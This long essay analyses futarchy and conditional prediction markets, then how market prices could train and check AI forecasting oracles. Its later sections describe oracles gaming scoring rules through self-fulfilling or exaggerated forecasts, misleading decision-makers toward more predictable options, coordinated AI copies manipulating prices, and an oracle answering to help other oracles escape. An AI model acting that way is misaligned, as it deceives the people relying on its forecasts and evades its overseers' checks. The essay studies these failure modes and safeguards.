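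A central bank could run three markets each week, one each for raising interest rates, lowering them and leaving them unchanged. Each market would forecast a score for the next forty quarters if the bank chose that option. The score could be, for example, growth minus unemployment minus inflation, with a small penalty for changing policy. Economists who disagreed with the result would have to persuade traders. But the bank could reverse this week's change next week, so I expect the three prices would be nearly identical.

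The mildest use of market prices is purely advisory. Since 1996, the Iowa Electronic Markets, which let people bet small sums on elections, have had contracts from which one can estimate a party's vote share given each possible opponent. According to Hanson, traders in 1996 always thought some other Republican would do better than Bob Dole, the eventual nominee, against Bill Clinton. Hanson also helped design a market that would have forecast events in the Middle East under different American policies. It ended in July 2003, before producing any such forecasts, after critics called it "Terrorism Futures".

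The prices on Dole's rivals are hard to interpret because bets on a candidate's vote share counted only if he won the nomination. A little-known governor would probably have won it only by turning out to be an excellent campaigner, and traders would have allowed for that. The price would then have been a poor guide to the vote share he would get if party leaders simply picked him.

### A good forecast of the wrong thing

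Laws have the same problem. Suppose a boom and a slump are equally likely, and welfare will be 80 in a boom and 40 in a slump. A proposed law would lower welfare by 5 in either case. An official sees the state of the economy before traders do and passes the law in 90 per cent of booms and 10 per cent of slumps, perhaps because the law costs money.

| Who decides | Chance of a boom if the law passes | Price if it passes | Chance of a boom if it fails | Price if it fails |
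|---|---|---|---|---|
| The official | 90% | 71 | 10% | 44 |
| A coin toss | 50% | 55 | 50% | 60 |

With the official in charge, a trader who expects the law to pass should also expect a boom. The first price is therefore 0.9 × 75 + 0.1 × 35, or 71, and the second is 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 40, or 44. The law itself lowers welfare by 5 points, but the official's habit of passing it in booms adds 32 points to the difference between the prices, so the law seems to raise welfare by 27. No trader has made a mistake, and anyone who bet against these prices would lose money on average.

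The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, compares conditional markets to observational studies, which have the same defect. A later post, *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, uses vitamin D as an example. People with high levels are about 56 per cent as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Randomised trials suggest that the vitamin itself may lower the risk a little. The price in a market on whether someone will die, conditional on high vitamin D, would also reflect the advantages of being rich and thin.

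Betting well in advance prevents the outcome from influencing the decision. If traders bet on Tesla's share price in six months' time, conditional on the board firing Elon Musk next week, a later fall in the price can't have caused the firing. But hidden motives can still make the conditional price a misleading guide to the effect of firing him. Dynomight imagines rumours that the chair of the board has come to hate Musk and might wreck the company to hurt him. If she fired him, the rumours would look more likely to be true, so the conditional price could be low even if a new chief executive would do better.

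Hanson has known about this problem since at least 1999 and calls it decision selection bias. *Decision Selection Bias* gives an example in which traders know only roughly what a company would be worth with and without its chief executive, while the board knows exactly. The board keeps the chief executive whenever that is better for the shares, so the price conditional on keeping him reflects only the cases where he is worth keeping. The prices therefore favour keeping him, although the traders' own information favours dismissal. Hanson designed this example as a worst case, and after plotting many other cases he concludes that the problem is rare. But in all of them the board is trying to maximise what the traders are forecasting. The official who passes laws in booms has a different goal, so the plots are a weak guide to politics.

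### Letting the prices decide

Hanson's main remedy is to let the market prices decide instead of the official. If the law passes only when its price is higher, the official's early look at the economy no longer affects which bets count. The prices return to 55 and 60, and the law fails. If the official trades on what he knows, both prices rise or fall together and the law still fails.

Dynomight argues that this isn't enough, giving the example of a bent coin that you think has a 40 per cent chance of landing heads. You can buy a contract that pays $1 for heads, but the coin will be tossed only if the final price is above 50 cents. Otherwise you get your money back. The contract is worth more than 40 cents to you, because the price is more likely to end above 50 cents if other traders have found evidence that the coin favours heads.

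Market prices can rank the wrong coin first. Coin A has a 60 per cent chance of landing heads. Coin B always lands the same way, with a 59 per cent chance that it's always heads. A bet on a coin pays $1 if it lands heads. The coin with the higher price at the close is tossed, and bets on the other are refunded. If you expect someone to discover the truth about B before the close, it's worth paying almost $1 for a bet on it, because you'll win if B always lands heads and get a refund if it always lands tails, since A will be tossed instead.

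Bolton Bailey turned this into a real market, with the truth about B revealed 24 hours before the close. Dynomight reports that traders did price B far above A, although everyone knew that A had the better chance. But the prices were right by the time the market closed, so a legislature that looked only at closing prices would not have been misled.

Dynomight then changed the rules so that the bias lasts until the close. Each day there is a one-in-30 chance that the market closes and a one-in-30 chance that traders learn the truth about B. The close and the news are equally likely to come first, and I calculate that a fair price for B before either happens is about 74 cents. If the market closes first, B is tossed instead of A. Here that lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point, but the error could be much larger. Even if B had only a 45 per cent chance of being the heads coin,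 it would trade at 62 cents and be chosen over A.

Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, agrees that prices are badly biased in both versions and that acting on them naively would be a mistake. He points out that the bias arises only when traders set a price, then new information arrives, and then someone decides. He advises avoiding this sequence by letting insiders trade and announcing clearly when the decision will happen. If the timing is uncertain, he recommends a separate market for each possible decision time, with three options, such as coin A, coin B or waiting.

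That answer seems right for a coin, but it is harder to apply to a law because the safeguards against noisy prices work against it. Suppose welfare will be 60 if a housing bill fails, and either 70 or 48, with equal chances, if it passes. The bill is slightly harmful, because expected welfare is 59 if it passes. A study has a 50 per cent chance of settling the question after three weeks, and the bill passes if its average price over four weeks is above 60. For the first three weeks, the fair price is 62.7, because a study showing 48 would make the bill fail and void the bets. If no study appears, the price drops to 59 in the last week, but the four-week average is still 61.8 and the bill passes.

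Hanson's two-week rule would reject this bill because it requires a gap in each week separately. His option of waiting would do even better. If the study were certain to come out next month, traders would value waiting at 65 and rejecting the bill now at 60. Both fixes are workable, but the designer has to think of them, and averaging prices over a longer period can make matters worse even though it seems like a sensible precaution.

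So8res, commenting on Dynomight's post, raised a different objection. Someone who pushes the bent coin's price over 50 cents can't treat the high price as evidence that other people know something. If you accidentally moved it from 40 to 51 cents with five minutes left, you should sell, since you still think the coin has a 40 per cent chance of heads. Dynomight concedes that the last bidder has a reason to be honest, but only if they know they are last, and worries that everyone would wait until the final second. So8res's point does limit how far traders can convince themselves to make a bad choice, but it doesn't help with the random close, because each trader there can expect the truth to come out before the bets count.

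Dynomight also gives a proof that no payout formula solves the problem. Suppose two traders agree about everything that would happen if a bill's price ended high enough to pass it, but disagree about what the bill would do if the price ended lower. Their bets are void in the cases they disagree about, so they bid the same amount under any formula, even though their estimates of the bill's effect differ. The proof is correct once a commenter's fix to one assumption is included, but it covers only a single contract. Another commenter noted that futarchy has a second market, which pays when the first is void. The two markets only have to give the better option the higher price, which they may do even when neither price is exactly right.

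In the comments, Dynomight asked Hanson several times whether he claims that prices converge on the effect a decision would cause. Hanson replied that prices converge on the most profitable estimate and that people should use the same estimate to decide, which isn't a direct answer. Since Hanson's later post, the two seem to disagree mainly about how often the bad sequence would occur in practice.

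Blockchain organisations are a natural place to test this approach. Buterin (2014) argues in *An Introduction to Futarchy* that they let people try new forms of governance quickly. Many have a token whose price can serve as the outcome, so traders needn't wait twenty years for a welfare score. But *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, describes several ways a proposer can raise the token's price in the market that is conditional on a proposal passing, without adding matching value for holders. The post concludes that such a system still needs human reviewers, a role similar to the one Hanson gives courts in reviewing laws.

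### A forecaster who gains by misleading

Even if no new information arrives, refunds can reward dishonesty when one trader knows much more than the others. Suppose a legislature will adopt whichever of two housing bills traders think is more likely to lower rents. The market price is 0.75 for bill A and 0.40 for bill B, and each market uses Hanson's automated market maker with b = 100. An expert knows that the true chances are 0.80 for A and 0.70 for B.

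If she reports both honestly, A passes, the bets on B are void, and she earns only 70 cents for improving the estimate of A. She could instead lower A to 0.69 and raise B to 0.70. B, the worse bill, then passes. She can expect $18.38 for correcting the larger error in the estimate of B, and her false report about A costs her nothing because the bets on A are void.

The lie works only if nobody corrects it. Another trader who knew that A's price should be 0.80 could move it back up from 0.69, and would then make A pass and earn about $3 on average. So the problem is worst in a thin market, or when one person can trade last.

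No proper scoring rule removes this incentive as long as the bill with the higher price always passes. The rule rewards honest forecasts about the bill that passes, but the expert can also choose which bill passes. To remove the incentive, the legislature must give every bill some chance of passing, whatever the prices, and adjust the payments for that chance.

Suppose the legislature adopts the bill with the higher price 90 per cent of the time and the other bill 10 per cent of the time. It also divides each of the expert's gains and losses by the probability of the bill it adopted. If A has the higher price, her expected payment is

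0.9 × (gain on A ÷ 0.9) + 0.1 × (gain on B ÷ 0.1) = gain on A + gain on B

The probabilities cancel, so she would expect the same total if B had the higher price. She can no longer profit by changing which bill passes, and she does best by reporting both honestly.

| Rule | Expected pay for honesty | Expected pay for the lie |
|---|---|---|
| Higher price always wins | $0.70 | $18.38 |
| Higher price wins 90% of the time, payments unadjusted | $2.47 | $16.30 |
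| Higher price wins 90% of the time, payments adjusted | $19.08 | $16.01 |

Occasional random decisions therefore aren't enough by themselves, because without the adjustment the expert still does far better by lying. Every option also needs some chance of being chosen, because the adjustment divides by that chance, which can't be zero. Payments must grow as the chance shrinks, so if the less popular bill passes only 1 per cent of the time, the legislature has to multiply payments on it by 100.

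### Deciding a few laws by lot

Random decisions also solve the problem of the official who sees the economy first. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson suggests rolling two dice and, if both show a one, tossing a coin to decide the policy. In the earlier example, a market that pays out only when the coin decides gives prices of 55 and 60, even though the official still makes 35 out of 36 decisions.

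He thinks this is effective but expensive, and that dropping a good change by chance does much less harm than adopting a bad one. So he proposes that a futarchy randomly reject about 5 per cent of the changes it would otherwise accept, which he says should give good estimates of what happens when changes are not adopted. A commenter asked whether the market wouldn't have to be conditional on the decision being random.

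The commenter appears to be right. If each law the official accepts has a 5 per cent chance of being rejected at random, the ordinary market's price for failure rises only from 44 to about 45.5, because most rejections still happen in slumps. In a separate market that counts only random rejections, the price for failure would be 76. Comparing this with 71, the price if the law passes, gives the correct loss of 5 points. Because random rejections are rare, the separate market would need larger stakes, as does any market whose judge seldom rules.

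The legislature could tie up less money by pooling bills. Suppose it considers 1,000 bills a year, picks one at random, and decides that one by coin toss. Market prices decide the other 999 bills, and bets on those don't count. To keep the rewards for research the same, b has to rise from 100 to 100,000, so moving a price from 0.5 to 0.8 costs $91,600 instead of $91.60. But a trader can use the same $91,600 in all 1,000 markets, since at most one will pay out. This suits a large firm that bets on every bill, but a tenant who knows a great deal about one housing bill would need a thousand times as much money as before.

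Another limitation of random rejection is that it never tests a law that traders wrongly dislike. Someone who thinks such a law would work can buy its contracts cheaply, but will almost always get a refund. Hanson's answer is to try the idea on a smaller scale first, or to use the same insight to bet on laws that do pass. The coin toss among 1,000 bills would occasionally test an unpopular law properly, but it would also occasionally enact a law that almost everyone expected to be a disaster. A government might then be tempted to toss the coin again, and if traders expected that, the bias would return.

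### Small effects and long waits

Most laws are too small for any of these markets to evaluate well. For a small error in the price, a trader's expected profit from correcting it is roughly

b·d² / [2p(1 − p)]

where p is the price and d is the size of the error. Because d is squared, a law with a tenth of the effect offers a hundredth of the profit. Take a price of 0.6. To offer a trader $1,000 for finding an error of 0.01, the sponsor needs a b of 4.8 million and risks losing $3.3 million. An error of 0.001 needs a b of 480 million and a possible loss of $333 million. These figures assume that the law is certain to pass, and they double if it has an even chance.

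Hanson's requirement of a clear gap protects against accidental approval, but it also blocks small improvements. He points out that many small changes can have a large effect together, so a proposer could bundle fifty useful bills worth 0.1 points each, for a total gain of 5 points. If someone added a harmful bill that lowered the total by half a point, the bundle would still gain 4.5 points and traders would approve it. The same requirement would then make the harmful bill hard to repeal on its own, because repealing it would gain too little to produce a clear gap.

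*Response to Suri Re Futarchy* also proposes narrower measures, such as regional welfare, but only for decisions too small to affect the standard measure. Using one shared measure keeps proposers from picking whichever one makes their bill look best, but it has a drawback that appears when the bets pay out.

Suppose other events typically move the national score by about 10 points either way, and a trader correctly believes that the price is 2 points too low. The score will end up above the price only about 58 per cent of the time. Over roughly 100 independent bets, this trader's results would be clearly better than a guesser's. But bets on laws passed in the same year all pay out according to the same national score, so they aren't independent. A recession could ruin even the best trader's bets on twenty laws at once, so those twenty results are little better evidence of skill than one result.

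Slow settlement matters because Hanson expects people who aren't really experts to lose their money eventually and stop betting. If the score takes twenty years to settle, this could take generations. Traders can sell their contracts sooner, but then they are betting on what later traders will think. Hanson suggests that the score could cover the next twenty years and add a term for welfare as the government defines it at the end of that period. That shortens the wait and accounts for part of the more distant future, but the added term depends on a definition that nobody has written yet.

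### Bets that nobody survives to collect

Merkle noticed that prices also leave out any future in which nobody can pay. Suppose a law has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone and would otherwise raise welfare from 60 to 63. If extinction counts as zero, the law would lower expected welfare to 50.4, but traders would price it at 63 and it would pass by 3 points. A war or financial crisis that destroys the exchange causes the same problem on a smaller scale.

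Merkle would have experts vote on the danger beforehand, while Hanson would include it in the welfare measure. Some years after the law passed, an agency would estimate how likely the law had been to destroy the country and reduce the welfare score by that percentage. An estimate of 20 per cent would cut the payout on the bets from 63 to 50.4. Traders would therefore have a reason to forecast the estimate, and the law would fail.

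The agency would have to be careful about how it used its own survival as evidence. Suppose that when the law passed, experts thought it equally likely that the danger was zero or 40 per cent, which gives an average of 20. Survival is more likely if there was never any danger, so a sensible agency would later lower its estimate to 15 per cent. The bets would then pay about 53.6, which is still low enough to stop this law. But an agency that updates this way will understate every such danger, because it reports only if it survives. It could avoid this by estimating the danger from what people knew when the law passed, but that estimate would be another expert judgement, with no later result to check it against.

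## Using market prices to train and check an AI oracle

A legislature needs prices for only a few bills at a time, but an AI oracle may answer thousands of questions a day. Its developers need scores for many of those answers, because training adjusts the oracle's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. They could open markets on some of the questions, wait for the bets to pay out, and reward the oracle according to the results. They could skip the wait by rewarding it for matching the current price. Or they could keep prices out of training and use them only to check the oracle's answers.

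Suppose the oracle has read a survey of builders that few traders know about, and estimates an 80 per cent chance that the housing law will lower rents. The market price is 0.60. If the developers reward the oracle by applying a proper scoring rule to the result, its expected reward is highest when it answers 0.80.

Now suppose they train it to match the price, with a penalty of (answer − price)². An answer of 0.80 gets a penalty of 0.04, while an answer of 0.60 matches the price and gets none, so the oracle learns to ignore the survey.

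Matching prices still has an advantage, because results are noisy as well as slow. Each law gives a single yes or no, so to estimate a 60 per cent chance to within about five points, the developers would need results from nearly 100 similar laws. A price that is typically five points out gives them an equally good estimate at once. Random errors in prices also tend to cancel over many questions, so the oracle could end up slightly more accurate than the prices it learned from. But it would still learn systematic errors. If prices drift towards 50 per cent on contracts that take a long time to settle, the oracle will learn to give answers that are too close to 50 per cent about the distant future.

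Matching fails if traders trust the oracle. Suppose the price moves 90% of the way towards the oracle's published answer. An answer of 0.95 then raises the price from 0.60 to 0.915, and the penalty falls from 0.12 to about 0.001, although nobody has learned anything about rents. The developers can avoid this by recording the price before they publish the answer.

When developers use the market price to check the oracle, a gap between 0.80 and 0.60 shows that the oracle and the traders disagree, but not which of them is wrong. The developers have to ask for reasons, and in this case they would find the survey. If they retrained the oracle until such gaps disappeared, they would again be training it to match the price. The comparison is also little use if the oracle saw the price before it answered.

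### When the forecast changes the result

Paying on results seems the best of these options for training, but it works as intended only if the answer has no effect on the result. A performative prediction is a forecast that changes the chance of what it forecasts. Suppose a government's oracle announces the risk of a run on a bank. If it announces a high risk, depositors rush to withdraw their money and the chance of a run becomes 99 per cent. If it announces a low risk, the chance stays at 10 per cent. Forecasts of 99 and 10 per cent are both honest, since each is correct once people have heard it. Their expected logarithmic scores are

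0.99·ln(0.99) + 0.01·ln(0.01) = −0.056

0.10·ln(0.10) + 0.90·ln(0.90) = −0.325

Training on these scores favours the panic, because a near-certain disaster is easier to predict than a small risk.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) defines a fixed point as a forecast that is still accurate after publication. The paper's bank example has fixed points at 10, 60 and 90 per cent. With its formula for how depositors react, however, the logarithmic rule gives the highest expected score to a forecast of about 97 per cent. Publishing that forecast causes a panic but raises the true chance to only about 94 per cent, so the forecast is still too high.

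An oracle can score better by exaggerating even when there is only one honest answer. Suppose each extra point in the forecast adds a quarter of a point to the true chance, and the only fixed point is 80 per cent. Under a squared-error rule, the expected penalty is 0.160 for saying 80 per cent and 0.149 for saying 95 per cent, even though saying 95 per cent raises the true chance to only 84 per cent. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule fails in some case like this. They also show that if the world's reaction varies smoothly and at random, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the average error was about as large as putting one outcome seven points too high and another seven points too low.

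Oesterheld and colleagues then look for a scoring rule that reduces the error. With two outcomes and a known limit on how strongly the forecast can affect the result, they can make the error as small as the sponsor likes by letting the stakes grow exponentially with the reported probability. Suppose a change of one percentage point in the forecast moves the true chance by at most half a point, and the sponsor wants errors below one point. An exponential rule that guarantees this penalises a small mistake about 4,000 times as heavily at 67 per cent as at 50 per cent, so an AI trained with it might give inaccurate forecasts near 50 per cent. They prove that any rule with the same guarantee must have stakes that vary this extremely.

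Such a rule also still rewards either the highest or the lowest fixed point most. A sponsor could design it to reward the calm forecast over the panic, but would need to know beforehand which outcome was bad. With three or more outcomes, such as rents falling, staying level or rising, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

Changing the training procedure works better in theory. The developers can publish a forecast, see how often bank runs follow, train the oracle to predict that frequency, and repeat. Each step treats the public's reaction as fixed, so the oracle isn't rewarded for influencing it. In Oesterheld and colleagues' bank example, a first forecast of 50 per cent drifts down to 10, and a first forecast of 70 drifts up to 90. Both final forecasts match the actual frequency of runs, but the first forecast determines whether a run becomes likely. A prediction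 market behaves in a similar way if every trader is small, because no trader can gain much by shifting the price to change the outcome.

Scoring the oracle only on past events removes the direct reward for causing panics, since its answers can't change what has already happened. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists ways the problem could still arise. A model might learn to compare possible answers by their expected score, and keep doing so once people use it and its answers affect events. Competition could also favour models whose forecasts come true because people believe them.

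### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a counterfactual oracle, which earns a reward only when its answer stays secret. Each answer has a small chance, say 1 per cent, of "erasure". If that happens, an automated system hides the answer, waits for the result and applies a proper scoring rule. The rest of the time, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people see what it wrote. The reward is

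R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 if the answer is hidden and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity to forecast, o is the oracle's answer and S is the scoring rule. Only the hidden cases affect the expected reward, and in those cases the answer can't influence F. The best answer is therefore the expected value of F when nobody reads the forecast. In the bank example, the oracle would report the risk of a run without an announcement, and starting a panic would earn it nothing.

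Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. A company earned its basic profit if nobody saw the forecast, and 70 per cent of its basic profit plus 60 per cent of the forecast if people did. For a company with a basic profit of 6, the oracle learned to forecast 6, and publishing that forecast raised the profit to 7.8. The error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but never on published ones. A published forecast of 10.5 would have come true, but the oracle wasn't trained to find forecasts that come true when people read them.

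This suits warnings, because people deciding whether to prevent a disaster need to know the risk if they do nothing. Advice about laws is harder. In an example from Armstrong and O'Rourke, asking whether a medical treatment will work gets a useful answer only if someone tries the treatment when the answer is hidden. Likewise, a legislature would sometimes have to pass the housing law without reading the forecast.

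The design also makes training slow, since at a 1 per cent chance of erasure the oracle learns from only one question in 100. The automated scorer must be impossible to manipulate. People whose answer is erased must also not ask a second oracle the same question, because the first would then learn to predict what happens after they read the second one's answer.

Several oracles can interfere with each other even if nobody asks twice. Suppose ten firms each run one, and each hides 1 per cent of its answers at random. When one oracle's answer is hidden, the public has a 91 per cent chance of seeing all nine of the others, so the oracles learn the effects of each other's announcements. To prevent this, all ten firms would have to hide their answers to the same question at the same time.

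Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design limits the oracle to a short list of safe answers, perhaps just yes or no. This leaves little room for manipulative wording, but a "yes" to the question about the bank could still start a run.

Later work has extended and questioned the counterfactual design. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, showed that it could work with a plain sequence predictor, which has no reward function. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) moves the erasures into the system's planning model. This avoids discarding real answers, but the forecast can then be only as good as the model's picture of a world without that forecast. According to *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, the safety of such oracles depends on the exact counterfactual, how the model represents it, and how several oracles interact. The versions people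 have some idea how to build are less safe than some that nobody knows how to build.

A commenter on *Oracle paper* suggested that if one escaped oracle might free all the others, an oracle could have a reason to give the kind of answer that gets oracles released, even when nobody will read that answer. In October 2026, *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* still listed performativity among the fundamental problems with oracles.

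### Two oracles with opposed scores

Hudson asks the oracle what would happen under each possible decision. If a forecast affects the world only through the decision, forecasting each option separately prevents the forecast from changing the outcome it predicts. But the oracle can then mislead people about the options to influence their choice, much like the expert who wanted the worse housing bill to pass because she could earn more by correcting its price. An oracle scored by the logarithmic rule has a different reason to lie, because it expects a better score if people choose an option whose outcome is easier to predict.

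Suppose law A has a 50 per cent chance of lowering rents and law B has a 25 per cent chance. The legislature will pass whichever has the higher forecast. B is worse but more predictable, so an oracle working alone can raise its expected score by claiming that A has only a 20 per cent chance.

Hudson adds a second oracle and pays each according to

own score − average score of the other oracles

The legislature uses the most favourable forecast it receives for each law. If the second oracle is honest, lying no longer pays:

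| First oracle's report | Working alone: law passed and expected score | With an honest rival: law passed and expected score |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | A, −0.693 | A, 0 |
| A has a 20% chance | B, −0.562 | A, −0.223 |
| B has a 60% chance | B, −0.815 | B, −0.253 |

If both oracles claimed that A had a 20 per cent chance, B would pass and each would score zero. Either could then gain 0.223 by telling the truth about A, which would cause A to pass. Hudson proves that when two or more oracles all know the true probabilities, the best option wins in every equilibrium and the forecasts for that option are honest. He also proves that any scoring rule that achieves this without favouring particular outcomes must make the oracles' scores add up to a constant.

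The oracles don't have to be accurate about options the legislature rejects. To get honest forecasts for some options it would otherwise reject, the legislature can choose at random among several options. It can leave out the terrible ones, whereas with a single forecaster every option needed some chance of passing. The legislature can also use the average forecast instead of the most favourable one, but with more than two oracles, the proof for a simple average requires that groups of oracles can change their reports together.

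Without the assumption that all the oracles know the truth, an oracle can gain by misreporting. Suppose B's chance is 45 per cent, but only the first oracle knows this, while the second still thinks it is 25. If both report honestly, A is chosen and each expects to score zero. If the first oracle instead reports 51 per cent for B, B passes and the first oracle expects to gain 0.087, because its forecast is still much more accurate than its rival's. A rival that expected this might respond, but Hudson's theorems don't cover the case, and he names it as the main open theoretical problem.

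His experiments gave more encouraging results for small disagreements. He trained neural networks in an artificial world with eight possible actions and eight outcomes. Without joint scoring, forecasts for the chosen action became very accurate, but accuracy across all the actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With joint scoring, accuracy and the decision-maker's results kept improving, even when random changes to the network made the two forecasts differ. Joint scoring also removed manipulation that a model had already learned. Hudson has not yet shown that these findings hold for real-world data.

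### How good AI forecasters are now

An AI that forecasts worse than the market can learn from its prices, but one that forecasts better would lose skill by matching them. In October 2025, the best human forecasters were clearly ahead of AI. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives average squared errors on the ForecastBench test that month of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) said that its professional forecasters still led and projected that AI systems would pass them by mid-2027.

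The gap seems to have closed faster than that. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute runs ForecastBench, which takes half its questions from prediction markets and similar sites and half from data series such as share prices. For the best system, built by Cassi AI, the p-value was 0.41, meaning that equally accurate forecasters would often show a gap that large by chance. Cassi's system also became the first named AI entry to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

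Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' services, replied in *Not So Fast* that the institute was comparing new AI systems with people who had made their forecasts in 2024. The two groups answered different questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for the questions' difficulty. The institute had already acknowledged this and plans to test superforecasters again this autumn.

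ForecastBench also gives entrants the market price for each market question. The pseudonymous Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared 527 entries with that price and found that 442 did significantly worse. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and both beat the price when Dominus tested each on its own. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* similarly found that, on 400 past questions, only one AI method significantly beat a simple baseline that used the crowd's estimate for market questions.

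ForecastBench gives perfect forecasts a score of 100 and a constant forecast of 50 per cent a score of 50. On market questions, its baseline models scored 51.5 without the market price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. These models are not the best systems, but their scores show how much of an AI's apparent skill can come from the price it is supposed to check. ForecastBench's superforecasters had also seen the prices.

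AI has continued to improve in live competition. On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The article also reports that the forecasting company FutureSearch had made 6 per cent since June on a $100,000 portfolio at Kalshi, and that a developer at another company, Preseen, had turned $35 into $1.94 million there in seven months. The second result may not be typical, because people who lost money with similar systems are less likely to advertise it. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches rather than strict tests of humans against AI.

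None of these results shows that AI can predict the effects of laws. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The institute's researchers expect gradual improvement and are preparing a new test. Some thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions.

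### A market full of copies

Buterin sees AI traders as a solution to thin markets. In a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Vitalik on AI and crypto* (2024), he argues that people won't bother with a market that has a $50 subsidy, but thousands of AIs will, since they work for less than a dollar an hour. With Hanson's market maker, $50 pays for a liquidity parameter b of about 72. A trader who correctly moves the price from 0.5 to 0.8 can then expect to make about $14. That is poor pay for a person who spends a day on research, but far more than an hour of an AI's time costs. Each question may earn a model little, but one that does well on all of them could make millions.

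Buterin would therefore keep the mechanism simple and let many AIs compete within it, instead of putting one AI in charge. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin calls ‘AI governance’ a “bad idea”* describes a version in which anyone can contribute a model and anyone can demand a spot check by a human jury. Distilled human judgement works similarly, through a contest to predict a jury's answers. With many competing models, someone who tricks one doesn't gain control of the whole system, and the owners of rival models can profit by exposing the mistake.

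That argument needs the models to make different mistakes. Suppose each of n traders has a typical error of σ, and the correlation between any two traders' errors is ρ. The variance of their average error is

σ²·[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

If σ is 10 points and the errors are independent, averaging 1,000 traders reduces the typical error to 0.3 points. If ρ is 0.5, averaging reduces the error only to 7.1 points, about the same as averaging two independent traders. The models in Kota's tests often failed on the same questions, even though different companies had built them. Copies of one model would probably fail together even more often.

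The check is weakest when those copies are copies of the oracle. Suppose the oracle overestimates the housing law's chance of lowering rents, putting it at 90 per cent when informed people would say 50. If those people set the price, the developers see a gap of 40 points. Now suppose traders using copies of the oracle hold 90 per cent of the money. If everyone has logarithmic utility, the price is the wealth-weighted average of the traders' estimates, 86 per cent, and the gap shrinks to four points. If the developers investigated only gaps of more than ten points, they would miss the error.

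The result can still correct it. If rents don't fall, the copies' share of the money drops from 90 to 64 per cent, and a few more such failures would leave them with little influence. But if the law takes ten years to show its effects, the copies will dominate for at least that long unless they also lose money on other questions. Veniamin Veselovsky, a co-founder of Preseen, says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that AI systems will soon dominate Kalshi and Polymarket, and that ordinary investors may soon be unable to profit there.

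Large numbers of copies also weaken the argument that markets avoid self-fulfilling forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues' result depends on each trader being small. A thousand copies that act separately might meet that condition, but if they coordinate their trades, they amount to one large trader. They could then profit by bidding up a contract on a bank run and frightening depositors into causing one. Similarly, under Hudson's joint scoring, two copies that always give the same answer both score zero whether they are right or wrong, so neither gains by being honest unless it can answer differently from the other.

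It adds to the problem that AI forecasters read the same sources. A reader of Astral Codex Ten predicts that campaigns will hide text on websites to mislead them. Another replies that good forecasting models learn to check a claim against several sources, and a third says this won't help if someone corrupts many sources at once.

Buterin's spot checks would help with some of this, since a human jury doesn't share the models' weights. But someone has to suspect a mistake before demanding a check, and traders who all rely on the same model have no reason to suspect one. Choosing questions at random, as in sampled judgement, would avoid that problem, provided the oracle couldn't persuade the jurors too.

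Marwala (2026) argues in *The AI Rules Are Being Rewritten By The Players Themselves* that no automated market should operate at a national scale without a stress test and a regulator who can halt it. One way to test a market used with an oracle could be to deliberately give a trial version of the oracle a false belief, run a market whose traders use the same models as traders in the real market, and see whether the price moves toward that belief.

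A cheaper test uses questions that have already resolved. The developers take the oracle's sealed answers and the market prices recorded before anyone saw those answers, combine the two in various proportions, and check whether any combination scores better than the oracle alone on held-out questions. If none does, the prices probably added nothing, either because the traders are copies of the oracle or because the oracle already has more information than they do. The test needs hundreds of results, so for now it would mostly cover elections, sport and economic statistics. Traders who are independent on those questions may still all rely on the same model when the question is whether a law will improve people's lives.

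## Trading to move the price

Price manipulation is trading to move the price away from the trader's own estimate. Suppose a developers' association thinks rents have a 50 per cent chance of falling if a housing law passes. It might still buy contracts until the price reaches 80 cents, because it wants the law to pass. Its purchases would change only the forecast, whereas bribing a judge or falsifying rent figures would change the result that decides which bets pay.

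If nobody acts on a price, traders have little reason, except publicity, to lose money distorting it. Once the price determines whether the law passes, distorting it can be worth as much to the association as the law itself. Even a trader with no stake in the law, like the expert betting on two housing bills, can sometimes profit from a worse decision. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) credits this result to Othman and Sandholm.

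Distorting the prices that train an AI oracle could be much cheaper. Suppose developers train an oracle to match prices on 1,000 similar questions about a company's products. Each question has its own automated market with b = 100 and a fair price of 0.50. The company can raise all 1,000 prices to 0.52 for an expected loss of 8 cents each, or $80 in total, and the oracle will learn to answer two percentage points too high. A trader who corrects one price can expect to earn only 8 cents.

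### What it costs to push a price

If p is the fair probability and q is the price after the push, a manipulator who holds the contracts until they pay out expects to lose

b·[p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

With b = 100, pushing a fair price of 0.5 up to 0.8 costs $91.6. The contracts pay $138.6 half the time, so the expected loss is $22.3. Halving the size of the push cuts the expected loss to about a quarter.

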